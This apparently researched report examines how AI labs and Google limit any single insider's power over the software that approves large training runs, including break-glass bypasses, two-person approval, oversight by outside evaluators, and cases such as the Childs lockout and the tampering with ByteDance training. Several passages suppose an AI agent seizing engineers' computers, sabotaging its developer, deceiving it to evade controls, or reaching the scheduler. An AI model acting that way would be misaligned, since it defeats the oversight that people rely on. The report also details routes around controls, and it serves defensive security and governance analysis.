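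Next, someone submits a request for Borg to run the program under a service identity, Google's version of a service account. Only the employees responsible for that service can make this request. Before the job starts, Borg Prime checks with BAB whether the program and its settings meet the policy for that identity. If they do, Borg Prime gives the job the cryptographic credentials it needs to communicate with other services. Otherwise, the job doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it was authorized to deploy software.

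BAB's default policy requires that Google can trace a program to its source code, and that both the code and the program's settings are in the repository. The rule about settings would help most with an approval gate. An engineer who wanted to weaken the program behind an admission webhook would need a reviewer to approve a change to its code, and also to approve running the unchanged program with a threshold of 6,000 processors instead of 1,000.

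Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks where a program came from and who reviewed it. It isn't an approval gate itself, because a well-reviewed program can still request far more chips than the lab has agreed to.

### Who can change the policy

A service's owners write its BAB policy when they first bring the service to Borg. Any later change to the policy counts as a code change and needs a review. Google requires approval from the system's owners and from at least one engineer other than the author. Two people can therefore change a policy, and both can belong to the team it restricts.

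The owners of a service with no access to sensitive data can require only that its code is traceable, or turn BAB off entirely. Other services need an approved exception for this, and Google doesn't say who approves it. A program that decides whether a training job may start might never touch user data, so a lab that copied Google's rules word for word could leave its approval gate in the loosest category. The lab should classify the gate as sensitive because of what it controls.

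Google says even less about the people who run BAB and Borg Prime. It mentions strict automated requirements and additional manual controls, without describing either. Borg Prime is also the certificate authority for jobs' credentials. Someone with root access to its machines could presumably start a job that BAB had never checked, just as someone with root on a Kubernetes control-plane machine can bypass admission policies. Google has not disclosed how many people have that access or whether they need a colleague's approval to use it.

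### Blocking, monitoring and the emergency flag

BAB can block a job when someone submits it, or only report it. In rare cases, a service's owners can opt out of blocking if they give an adequate justification, and BAB then only monitors the service's jobs.

BAB monitors every job for as long as it runs, checking it at least once a day against the current policy, including any updates made since the job started. If a job breaks the policy, BAB notifies the service's owners, who may be the people who started the job. Google doesn't say that BAB stops the job. A job on 5,000 processors could use 120,000 processor-hours before the daily check.

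In an emergency, a developer can add a flag to the request, and Borg will run code that nobody has reviewed. The flag also works if Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) itself breaks and blocks everything. The developer has to give a justification. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of the code and notifies the team that owns the service identity and Google's central security team.

Google doesn't mention the developer needing anyone's approval before using the flag. Going by the published description, a developer who can deploy a service can use it alone, and the security team learns of it afterwards.

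Barrett and colleagues recommend tying each justification to a numbered record, such as an incident or a support case, so that software can confirm the record exists and fits the request. A lab could have its software reject the flag unless an open incident affects that service, rather than accept a typed reason such as "urgent fix".

### Zero Touch Prod

BAB controls which software runs, but not every command an engineer can give. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) points out that engineers could still shut down a service alone, or roll it back to an old version with a known security flaw. The old version had passed its review at the time. An approval gate has the same weakness, because a version from before the lab introduced the size limit would still have a valid certificate.

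In a talk, two engineers from Google's Zurich office described Zero Touch Prod, a broader rule for changes to the company's production systems, which run its live services. Software must make each change or check it beforehand, unless an engineer uses an emergency "break-glass" route that leaves an audit record.

Czapiński and Wolafka justified the rule with a calculation that assumed a healthy on-call rota needs 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person independently has a probability *p* of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, that chance is just under 1.4% for 14 people and more than 75% for 1,400.

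The 0.1% is an assumption, but the formula applies to deliberate misuse as well as to typing errors. If six people could delete a policy instead of forty, the chance that at least one of them misuses that access would fall from 3.9% to 0.6%. The independence assumption is less reliable for misuse, since an executive could pressure all six at once.

Google also estimated how many outages the rule would have prevented. Its engineers decided which kinds of outage were in scope, examined a sample of the reports that teams write after outages, and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented about 13% of the outages in scope or reduced their harm, and that the savings would be significantly larger than the cost of adopting it.

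*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, gives the same figure but describes it as about 13% of "all Google-evaluated outages", which could be a larger group than the outages in scope. Neither version gives the sample size or the criteria, so the 13% is a rough internal estimate. It also covers only outages, and an insider who quietly opened an approval gate wouldn't cause one.

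The software that makes changes under Zero Touch Prod also has only the rights its task requires, and it changes a few machines at a time. Critical systems query a central safety check before they act, and the check might block the shutdown of a service that people are using. Czapiński and Wolafka mention that Google can use this check to freeze all production changes during an outage. A lab that had paused its training could similarly freeze the approval gate's settings until the pause ended.

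### A second person for each command

Google's engineers mostly administer systems by typing commands, and one wrong word in some commands can take down a service. Google therefore built the Tool Proxy, a program that runs the commands for the engineers. In the book's example, a member of an administrators' group may run any Borg command once someone from a separate group of leads has approved it.

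The engineer sends the command to the proxy instead of to Borg. The proxy logs it, confirms that the engineer is in the right group, and waits for one of the leads to approve it. It then runs the command and sends back the result. Google changed the receiving system to refuse administrative commands from anywhere else, except in break-glass situations, so engineers can't simply bypass the proxy.

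This is multi-party approval, which Google calls multi-party authorization. Unlike the merge rule at OpenAI, it applies to commands on the running system as well as to files in a repository. A lab could put a similar proxy in front of Kubernetes or Slurm.

Barrett and colleagues explain that how much the second person's approval helps depends on what they are asked to approve. Many companies ask for approval only when an engineer joins a powerful group, and the approver doesn't see what the engineer does afterward. An approver who sees one specific command can be much more confident about the result. In OpenAI's AccessManager, as described in 2024, an approver grants a role. A proxy could instead show the approver a request to raise the threshold from 1,000 processors to 6,000, which is much easier to judge.

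The two people in a multi-party approval usually work on the same kind of company computer, so an intruder who can take over one may be able to take over the other and approve the request. To address this, Google has the engineer confirm very risky operations on a separate, more tightly secured phone. Barrett and colleagues note that the phone alone doesn't protect against insiders, since the engineer is confirming their own request, and they recommend combining it with a second person's approval. The combination would suit a lab whose AI agents work on its engineers' computers, because an agent that had gained control of both computers still couldn't confirm the operation on the phone.

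An attacker could then target the proxy's own policy, because anyone who can edit it can remove the approval requirement. Anyone who manages the group of leads can add an accomplice to it. Google usually runs the Tool Proxy as a Borg job, so BAB should require a review before anyone changes the proxy's program or settings. Members of the team that can deploy the proxy with the emergency flag can still act alone.

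### When the approval system is down

Each of these controls can fail, and Google keeps a way to bypass each one. The table lists BAB's emergency flag and the routes that Czapiński and Wolafka proposed for the proxy.

| What has failed | What an engineer can do | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| BAB, or a service that needs an unreviewed fix | Deploy with the emergency flag and a justification | The central security team and the service's owners |
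| The service that collects approvals | Call its on-call engineers, or ask to act alone with a justification | Ideally the security team |
| Something the proxy depends on | Call the team responsible, or ask the proxy's team to turn on its break-glass mode | The team that gets the call |
| The proxy | Request temporary membership of the group with direct access | Not stated |

Google has therefore removed much of its engineers' everyday power, but one person can still act alone. If a service that controlled large training jobs had the 14 engineers that Czapiński and Wolafka assume, all 14 might be able to use the emergency flag. Google hasn't published the real numbers, or how often anyone uses these routes. The talk recommends tracking the number of people in production groups and the use of emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

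Some of Google's break-glass routes work only from certain physical locations. Barrett and colleagues recommend that break-glass network access be available only from "panic rooms", which have extra controls on who can enter. A lab could require the same for any emergency change to its approval gate, so that an engineer couldn't make one from home without anyone seeing.

### What a younger lab could copy

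Google says BAB was easier to adopt because most teams already shared a single repository, review process, build system and way of deploying software, which a young lab may lack. Google still started with volunteers, set up a team to manage the change, and found someone in each product group to take responsibility before making BAB mandatory. Barrett and colleagues describe a shared authorization library that lets Google add multi-party approval to every service with a single change. A lab whose teams each wrote their own access checks would have to change them one by one.

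The approval service and the proxy also need on-call staff, because engineers can't do normal work when either is down. By Google's standard of 14 people per rota, a lab with 18 infrastructure engineers would need most of them for the approval service alone. The lab would have to let engineers cover several systems at once, which would probably slow repairs.

Research is also harder to review than a finished product. Researchers may change their code many times a day, and reviewing each experiment would slow them badly. Google exempts iterative machine-learning development from human review before deployment and uses other controls, which it doesn't describe. Job sizes also change quickly. Wongpanich and colleagues show that very large jobs took a growing share of Google's internal TPU fleet within a single year, so by December routine runs might exceed a size threshold that only exceptional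 runs exceeded in January.

Most of these burdens come from protecting everything. An approval gate consists of a few settings and one or two programs, which rarely change. A lab can require a second person to approve every change to the gate without restricting its researchers' experiments. Because jobs above the threshold are few and expensive, the lab could also require reviewed code and settings for them. Otherwise, someone could get approval for one large run and use the processors for another.

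A lab also doesn't have to build every part itself. Google Cloud sells a version of the BAB check for Kubernetes, which *Deploy only what you trust* introduced as a defence against insiders who bypass the deployment pipeline. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a 2024 conference talk, argues that other companies can adopt Zero Touch Prod a step at a time. Anthropic argued in 2023 that small labs can adopt two-person controls too.

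The optimists seem right about the approval gate, since a proxy that handles half a dozen commands is a modest project compared with what Google built. Taking direct access away from the engineers who now have it is harder, but any engineer who still holds cluster-admin can bypass the proxy. Removing that access is easier at a lab with 20 such engineers than at one with 400, which is a reason to do it early.

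### Google DeepMind's commitments on insiders

Google's infrastructure papers describe what the company does in practice, while its commitments about AI are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's AI lab manages severe risks from its models. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April and was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July.

The framework takes its security levels from RAND, a research organisation that has ranked ways of protecting model weights. Version 3.1 adds a Level 2+, which is meant to counter insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes this as a higher standard for misuse risks. The measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and searching the training data for signs of tampering. Google DeepMind recommends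 this level for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation.

Preventing "unilateral access" first appears at Level 3, for models that have already sped up AI development substantially, and only as a measure that the level "may include". Google DeepMind currently considers baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to address the risk of employees misusing a model's dangerous abilities.

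That is weaker than the BAB paper's premise that Google shouldn't have to rely on any single employee's good intentions. The two documents are about protecting different things, and Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends. A Google engineer may well need a colleague's approval today for changes that the framework doesn't mention.

The framework's security levels are meant to stop people from stealing or altering weights, and the framework doesn't mention the scheduler. Its safeguards against misuse apply before Google DeepMind releases a model to outsiders, and it states that further development doesn't require them. An employee who started a larger training run without approval might break an internal Google rule, but the framework doesn't commit the company to having software that would block the job.

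## Anthropic's published two-person rules and who outside can check them

Google DeepMind's framework lists preventing unilateral access only as something its higher security levels may include. Three years earlier, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed a much broader rule, under which nobody would have persistent access to production-critical environments. Engineers would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The rule would apply to every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models.

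A training cluster's scheduler is one of those systems. If Anthropic applied the rule in full, none of its engineers would have standing access to cluster-admin or Slurm's Operator rank. But the coworker would approve access rather than a particular change, so a lab that copied the rule would still need something like Google's proxy. Without one, an engineer who got two hours of cluster-admin to repair a network fault could finish in 20 minutes and use the remaining time to raise the approval gate's threshold.

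Anthropic was still implementing two-party control when it published the proposal in July 2023.

### What Anthropic had in place by May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is more detailed. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first used for its model Claude Opus 4, partly to stop people from stealing the weights. They include two-party control, but its scope is narrower than in 2023. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorization at the time. The permission expires automatically.

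An engineer can change an approval gate without touching the weights, so this control doesn't protect the gate directly. It would protect the gate indirectly if Anthropic treated cluster-admin as access to weights, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. Treating it that way would be sensible, because someone who can run any program on the training machines can often read the weights stored there.

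Anthropic's rules for changing code are more relevant to the approval gate. For repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes, signed commits, and named teams as owners of the most important files. These rules would protect an approval gate well if Anthropic classifies it as security infrastructure. But someone could just as easily classify it as research tooling, since it is mostly used to allocate processors.

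Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to pull requests that colleagues have already approved. Changing 1,000 processors to 6,000 alters only one digit, so it could count as a minor update. Anthropic describes Claude as assisting the reviewers, so a person may still look at each change, but changes to the files that control the approval gate should not be eligible for any faster review.

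Anthropic came closest to describing the scheduler's configuration in a list of non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024, which included defining all new production infrastructure in code and having its Security team review infrastructure changes. The 2025 report lists security review of infrastructure changes among the measures in place but gives no details. If the scheduler's settings count as infrastructure, someone outside the team that wants the processors would see a proposal to raise the threshold, whereas OpenAI's merge approvals might come from two teammates. But engineers often use "production" to mean systems that serve customers, so the plans may not cover a research cluster. The review also wouldn't cover edits made directly in the cluster.

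In the same report, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. New controls normally have some, and emergency access for administrators is a likely example.

### Whether a cluster administrator is a "sophisticated" insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the edition of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks then in force, divides insider risk into two classes based on access. "Basic" risk comes from insiders with no access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" risk comes from insiders who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access, whether or not they are skilled at deception. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and left sophisticated ones out of scope.

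By that wording, a cluster administrator is almost certainly a sophisticated insider, because cluster-admin lets its holder run programs on the machines that process a model's weights during training. Replacing standing access with access on request doesn't change this, because people who can request access are in the same class. All 18 engineers on the rota described earlier would be sophisticated insiders all year, even though only one holds the emergency right in any given week.

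Some people who could switch off the gate would count as basic insiders. For example, the repository administrator who can change the merge rule and the person who edits the on-call rota may have no rights in the cluster. Anthropic's promise covers them, but only for the theft of model weights, so it wouldn't be broken if one of them helped to start an unapproved training run.

Until May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It gave two reasons for excluding more people. First, the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the few employees who could steal one hardly affect that risk. Second, the main danger in its scenarios about automated AI research is an AI system sabotaging the company on its own. These are fair reasons for not spending more on preventing theft, but they don't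 apply to the approval gate, because a single administrator can start a run alone.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which means only that Anthropic didn't claim its controls were strong enough to stop them. These insiders still face controls, including two-party control for people who handle weights. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats.

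### A dispute about who counts as an insider

In late 2025, a critic argued online that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centres. The critic reasoned that a team at one of these companies, backed by a senior executive, would have physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

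A member of Anthropic's security leadership replied that ASL-3 applies to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including cloud partners' environments. Another employee said the scenario had been out of scope since the May 2025 change, because the exclusion of sophisticated insiders could cover people at partner companies. The critic objected that hardly anyone would call Amazon's staff Anthropic's insiders, and estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

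The employee explained that they had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. They had asked around and still didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. On this narrower reading, cloud staff who can only reach the machines physically are in scope, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own operators can't read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections.

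Nobody outside could inspect the data centres, so the exchange didn't settle whether Anthropic was in breach, but it showed that the class is hard to define. On the narrower reading, a scheduler administrator without authorised access to weights moves from the excluded class to the protected one. A lab writing a similar policy could avoid the confusion by listing the roles it means, such as cluster-admin and root on the control plane.

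### The policy since 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An approval gate would have been a natural way to enforce such a pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

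The recommendations on insiders go much further than ASL-3. They apply to AI that can automate the work of top research teams, which Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly do as soon as early 2027. A developer of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use its models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and on the most privileged technical employees, who would surely include the people who run the clusters.

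However, Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. The recommended controls are meant to stop insiders from getting around the rules on how they may use a model, so they might not stop someone from training a new one without approval.

Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so two-party control over weights should still exist in some form. Its policy also has a Responsible Scaling Officer approve relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, which would make that officer an obvious approver for large training runs. But the policy doesn't require software to check for the officer's approval, so the scheduler might start a run that the officer had refused.

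Anthropic is relying more on monitoring to guard against its own insiders. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. AI would search them for concerning behaviour by both people and AI systems. If the records include the scheduler's settings, and the scheduler's administrators can't edit them, this would be a good way to notice that someone had changed the gate, though only after the change was made. Anthropic describes its roadmap items as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

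The October update added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because Anthropic is building more data centres and running more machines directly instead of through a cloud provider's management layer. If control of those machines passes from the provider's staff to Anthropic's, more Anthropic employees may be able to bypass an admission policy by controlling the machines it runs on, even as monitoring improves.

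### Six evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes.

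METR had much less to work with in its earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October under the older terms, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even a candid reviewer who sees only the report can't discover an administrator whom it leaves out.

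Direct access has already revealed more. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The six evaluators could probably find out who can change an approval gate. They would need to see the cluster's role bindings, the cloud account's permissions, the repository's merge rules and the list of people with root on the control plane. An internal risk team can presumably get all of these by asking.

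Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic has published no commitment about who administers its scheduler, so METR has nothing to verify on that point and may have no particular reason to ask. Amodei also promised that evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models, which gives METR a better reason to look. Apollo Research, another evaluator, supports a broad remit in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

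If METR compiled a list, Anthropic would be right to keep the names private, because an intruder could use them to choose whose accounts to steal. METR could instead publish numbers, which would reveal little. For example, it could report that 11 people can raise the size limit alone and that three of them work for the team that requests the most processors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, but those terms don't remove the objections.

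Six people can't watch everything at Anthropic, but they could count a cluster's administrators in a few weeks without any authority over the company. Independence would matter once they had the count, because if the number were embarrassing, METR might be reluctant to publish it and Anthropic might be reluctant to let the arrangement continue.

The evaluators also need checking. They only need to read the gate's settings, so their accounts should be read-only. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. It believes nobody reached anything sensitive, but an intruder could use an evaluator's account to get into the lab's systems.

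Anthropic's other outside checks would reveal less. Its policy requires an external review of a Risk Report when the report covers models that have reached the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can request a review of all or part of a report, but that review may stay private. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without examining the cluster.

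In a follow-up letter about security incidents at Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully answered several questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. If those systems include the scheduler's control plane, the model might also be able to change the approval gates.

### What the law would bring to light

Four sets of rules require labs to tell outsiders something about their safety practices. None of them asks for a list of scheduler administrators.

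| Rule | In force | Relevant duty | Would it reveal who can change the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Commission can enforce the underlying act since August 2026 | Protect unreleased weights against insiders | Not to the public, but the Commission could ask |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Probably only if an employee spoke up |
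| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Possibly, to the auditor |

Anthropic has signed the EU code, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is the most explicit of the four about insiders. Its measures include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. A cluster administrator might well need such a check, but a clean record doesn't show whether they need a colleague's agreement to change a setting. Companies give their full safety documents to the European Commission's AI Office and publish at most a summary, so an official who asked about the scheduler could learn the answer without it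 becoming public.

California requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from people inside the company as well as outside. Anthropic meets such legal requirements in documents separate from its own policy. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, was published in December 2025 and covers the protection of weights. The law lets companies leave out details that would endanger their security, which could easily include the number of people with cluster-admin access.

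California's incident-reporting rules would not cover most misuse of the gate. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so an engineer who started an unapproved run would not normally trigger a report. An AI system that deceived the company to get around its controls could trigger one even if nobody was hurt, as long as the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The same change to a threshold might therefore be reportable if an AI agent made it but not if an employee did.

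SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of an answer. But its main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who knows how many people hold cluster-admin rights may only maintain the cluster, and so might not qualify.

New York's law adds little to outsiders' ability to check these rules. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents is much shorter than California's, but it helps only if the lab notices that someone changed the gate and classifies the change as a critical incident.

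Illinois has the most promising rule, because an auditor can examine a lab's systems instead of relying on what the lab publishes. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Much will depend on the standard the auditors use. If it is the lab's own safety framework, and the framework doesn't mention an approval gate, they could finish the audit without asking who administers the scheduler. A lab could give them a reason to ask by adding a sentence to its framework before 2028 that commits it to require a second person's approval for any change to the gate.

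## Four incidents in which one insider or one AI agent could act alone

Nobody is publicly known to have switched off an approval gate to start a training run. The closest evidence comes from comparable systems in which one person or AI agent could change or withhold something important without a colleague's agreement. The four incidents in this section involved a city's computer network, a research team's training jobs, a chatbot's instructions and a cloud service. These incidents are poor evidence of how often administrators misuse their rights, because an incident usually becomes public only when it causes visible trouble.

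### San Francisco's only network administrator

Most ways of protecting an approval gate reduce the number of people who can change it. In 2008, the only person who could still administer San Francisco's city network refused to give up control.

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the city's telecommunications department. In 2005 he began building FiberWAN, a network that connected city departments to email, databases and the internet. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), Childs and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, both had the administrative password at first, and every network engineer could see the network's settings. When Ybanez returned from another assignment in spring 2007, the passwords had changed and the backup copies of the settings were no longer on a shared server. Childs wouldn't give him the new passwords, in case he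 passed them on to management.

Childs could make himself the only administrator because any administrator could shut out all the others. Kubernetes has the same weakness, since any cluster-admin can delete the bindings that give colleagues the role. A lab that requires a second person's approval to change the gate should also require it to remove an administrator.

In July 2006, after outages that chief operating officer Richard Robinson blamed partly on undocumented changes, a city memo reminded engineers to record every change to the network and threatened disciplinary action. The memo didn't require them to get anyone's agreement before making a change.

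Childs's manager, Herbert Tong, discovered the problem in May 2007, when he asked Ybanez to fix a fault while Childs was away and Ybanez said he couldn't log in. Tong understood the danger, but he was under pressure to finish the network, which he thought would take another six to nine months, and he feared that Childs would work less if confronted. He also believed that a new administrator could reset the passwords if necessary. When Childs took long periods of leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened each time to show he hadn't used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

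By February 2008 Tong had changed his mind. He told Childs to give the passwords to Ybanez, and later to Tong himself, and Childs refused both times. By March, Childs had set up the main devices to lose their settings if anyone tried to reset a password, which ruined Tong's fallback plan. In June, after Childs angrily confronted a security manager who was inventorying the network's devices, Robinson learned that Childs was the only administrator. Tong had known for 13 months. A lab should regularly tell someone outside the team how many people can change its gate, so that the information doesn't stop with a manager who has a deadline.

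The city reassigned Childs on 9 July 2008, and he gave his managers passwords that didn't work. For the next 12 days nobody else could administer the network. It kept running, but staff couldn't diagnose faults or change settings for the more than 65 departments that used it. They also postponed maintenance on the data centre's power supply, because a power cut might have erased the settings. Childs gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, on 21 July. A jury later convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services. The court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay almost $1.5 million in restitution. He argued on appeal that the law was meant for hackers, not employees, but the appeal court upheld the conviction.

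Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. Some of his objections had merit. At the meeting on 9 July, his managers asked for the passwords with a speakerphone connected to a room of other staff and contractors, and three experts testified that sharing them that way would have been unwise. An administrator's ability to refuse an order can also be valuable, for instance when an executive wants an approval gate opened for an unapproved run. But Childs's refusal blocked everyone, including people with a legitimate reason to log in.

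Within days of regaining control, the city gave a new principal engineer and several colleagues administrative access to the network and put a backup of the settings back on a shared server. That removed the risk of another lockout by one person, but if each engineer had full access, any of them could make a harmful change alone.

A lab can reduce both risks by naming five owners of the approval gate and requiring any two of them to approve a change. Nobody can then open the gate alone, and a repair is blocked only if four of the five refuse. If the gate had only two owners, either one could block a repair by refusing.

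The city's background checks didn't offer much protection either. Childs had felony convictions that he didn't disclose when he was hired. When the city began connecting police systems to the network, everyone working on them had to pass a criminal background check. Childs was reluctant to take one, so Tong and law enforcement officials let him do the work escorted by Ybanez, who had passed. Ybanez could watch Childs work, but he had no administrative access to FiberWAN and couldn't log in afterwards to inspect the result, which made him a much weaker safeguard.

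### ByteDance's intern

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model. According to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, ByteDance alleged in an internal memo of 5 November that the intern, surnamed Tian, was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated and deliberately tampered with code in June and July, significantly disrupting training for a research project. TechNode (2024) reports that the intern was a doctoral student who used a vulnerability in outside software to insert harmful code into the team's shared training resources.

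These reports don't describe Tian as an administrator. If the account is right, an ordinary researcher's access was enough, because other people's compute jobs depended on something Tian could alter. ByteDance hasn't said publicly whether anyone was supposed to review such changes or how it discovered the tampering.

The amount of damage is disputed. In October 2024, a message spread on the Chinese social network WeChat claiming that the intern had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said its commercial projects, online operations and large language models were unaffected (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). It also denied that the damage exceeded $10 million, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The intern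 had worked in advertising technology, and ByteDance said he had no experience with its AI Lab.

If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, 8,000 of them cost $384,000 a day. At that rate, losing $10 million would mean wasting the whole cluster for about 26 days, which is possible if the tampering went unnoticed for much of June and July. ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), enough to rent the cluster for just under three days. The lawsuit therefore fits ByteDance's account of a limited disruption better than it fits the rumour. But a company may sue a former intern for less than it lost, and ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the damage.

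Most of the measures ByteDance made public were punishments. It reported Tian to his university and to two industry alliances, one of which fights corporate fraud. It then sued him, also demanding a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November, as Xu reported in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024). Marketing-Interactive adds that ByteDance told all its employees what had happened and hoped the lawsuit would prevent similar incidents. These measures may deter other unhappy interns, but they don't remove the access that made the tampering possible. ByteDance may also have tightened its access rules without announcing it.

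An approval gate wouldn't have stopped this, because the tampering disrupted training that other people were already running. The alleged motive is more relevant, because under a gate some teams get thousands of processors while others have to wait, which is likely to leave some people as dissatisfied as Tian reportedly was. That is another reason to keep the gate's administrators out of the teams that request the processors.

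ByteDance's case also shows why a lab needs to protect the software its gate uses as well as the gate's settings. If the gate's program uses a shared library that any researcher can edit, any of them may be able to change what the gate does. The lab should give the gate its own copies of the software it uses and review them as strictly as the gate's settings.

### xAI's review of changes to Grok

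Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on his social network X. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions the company gives the model before a user's question. The system prompt, like an approval gate's threshold, is a short piece of configuration, and changing a line of it can affect everyone who uses the system.

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began making claims to users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated. VentureBeat quotes xAI as saying that an unauthorized modification instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". The company had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, according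 to The Decoder (2025).

xAI didn't say who made the May change, what access they had or how they avoided the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also didn't say what had happened to the personnel involved. Those details would show whether xAI needed to remove an exemption from its merge rule or take away direct access to the running prompt.

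xAI promised additional checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. The promise suggests that some employees could still do so in May, three months after the first incident. The company may have disciplined someone or tightened its rules in February, but if so, those steps didn't close every route. After an incident, a lab should list all the ways someone could have made the same change, not just the one they used.

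The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can comment on changes. This makes secret edits riskier for the person making them, but an edit made only in the running system wouldn't appear on GitHub.

A lab could copy this idea internally by showing the gate's current threshold and exemptions on a page every employee can read. The page should take the settings from the running cluster, so it also shows changes made outside the repository. A researcher whose job is waiting for approval would have good reason to check it. Someone other than the gate's administrators should run the page, since anyone who controls it could make it show the old threshold.

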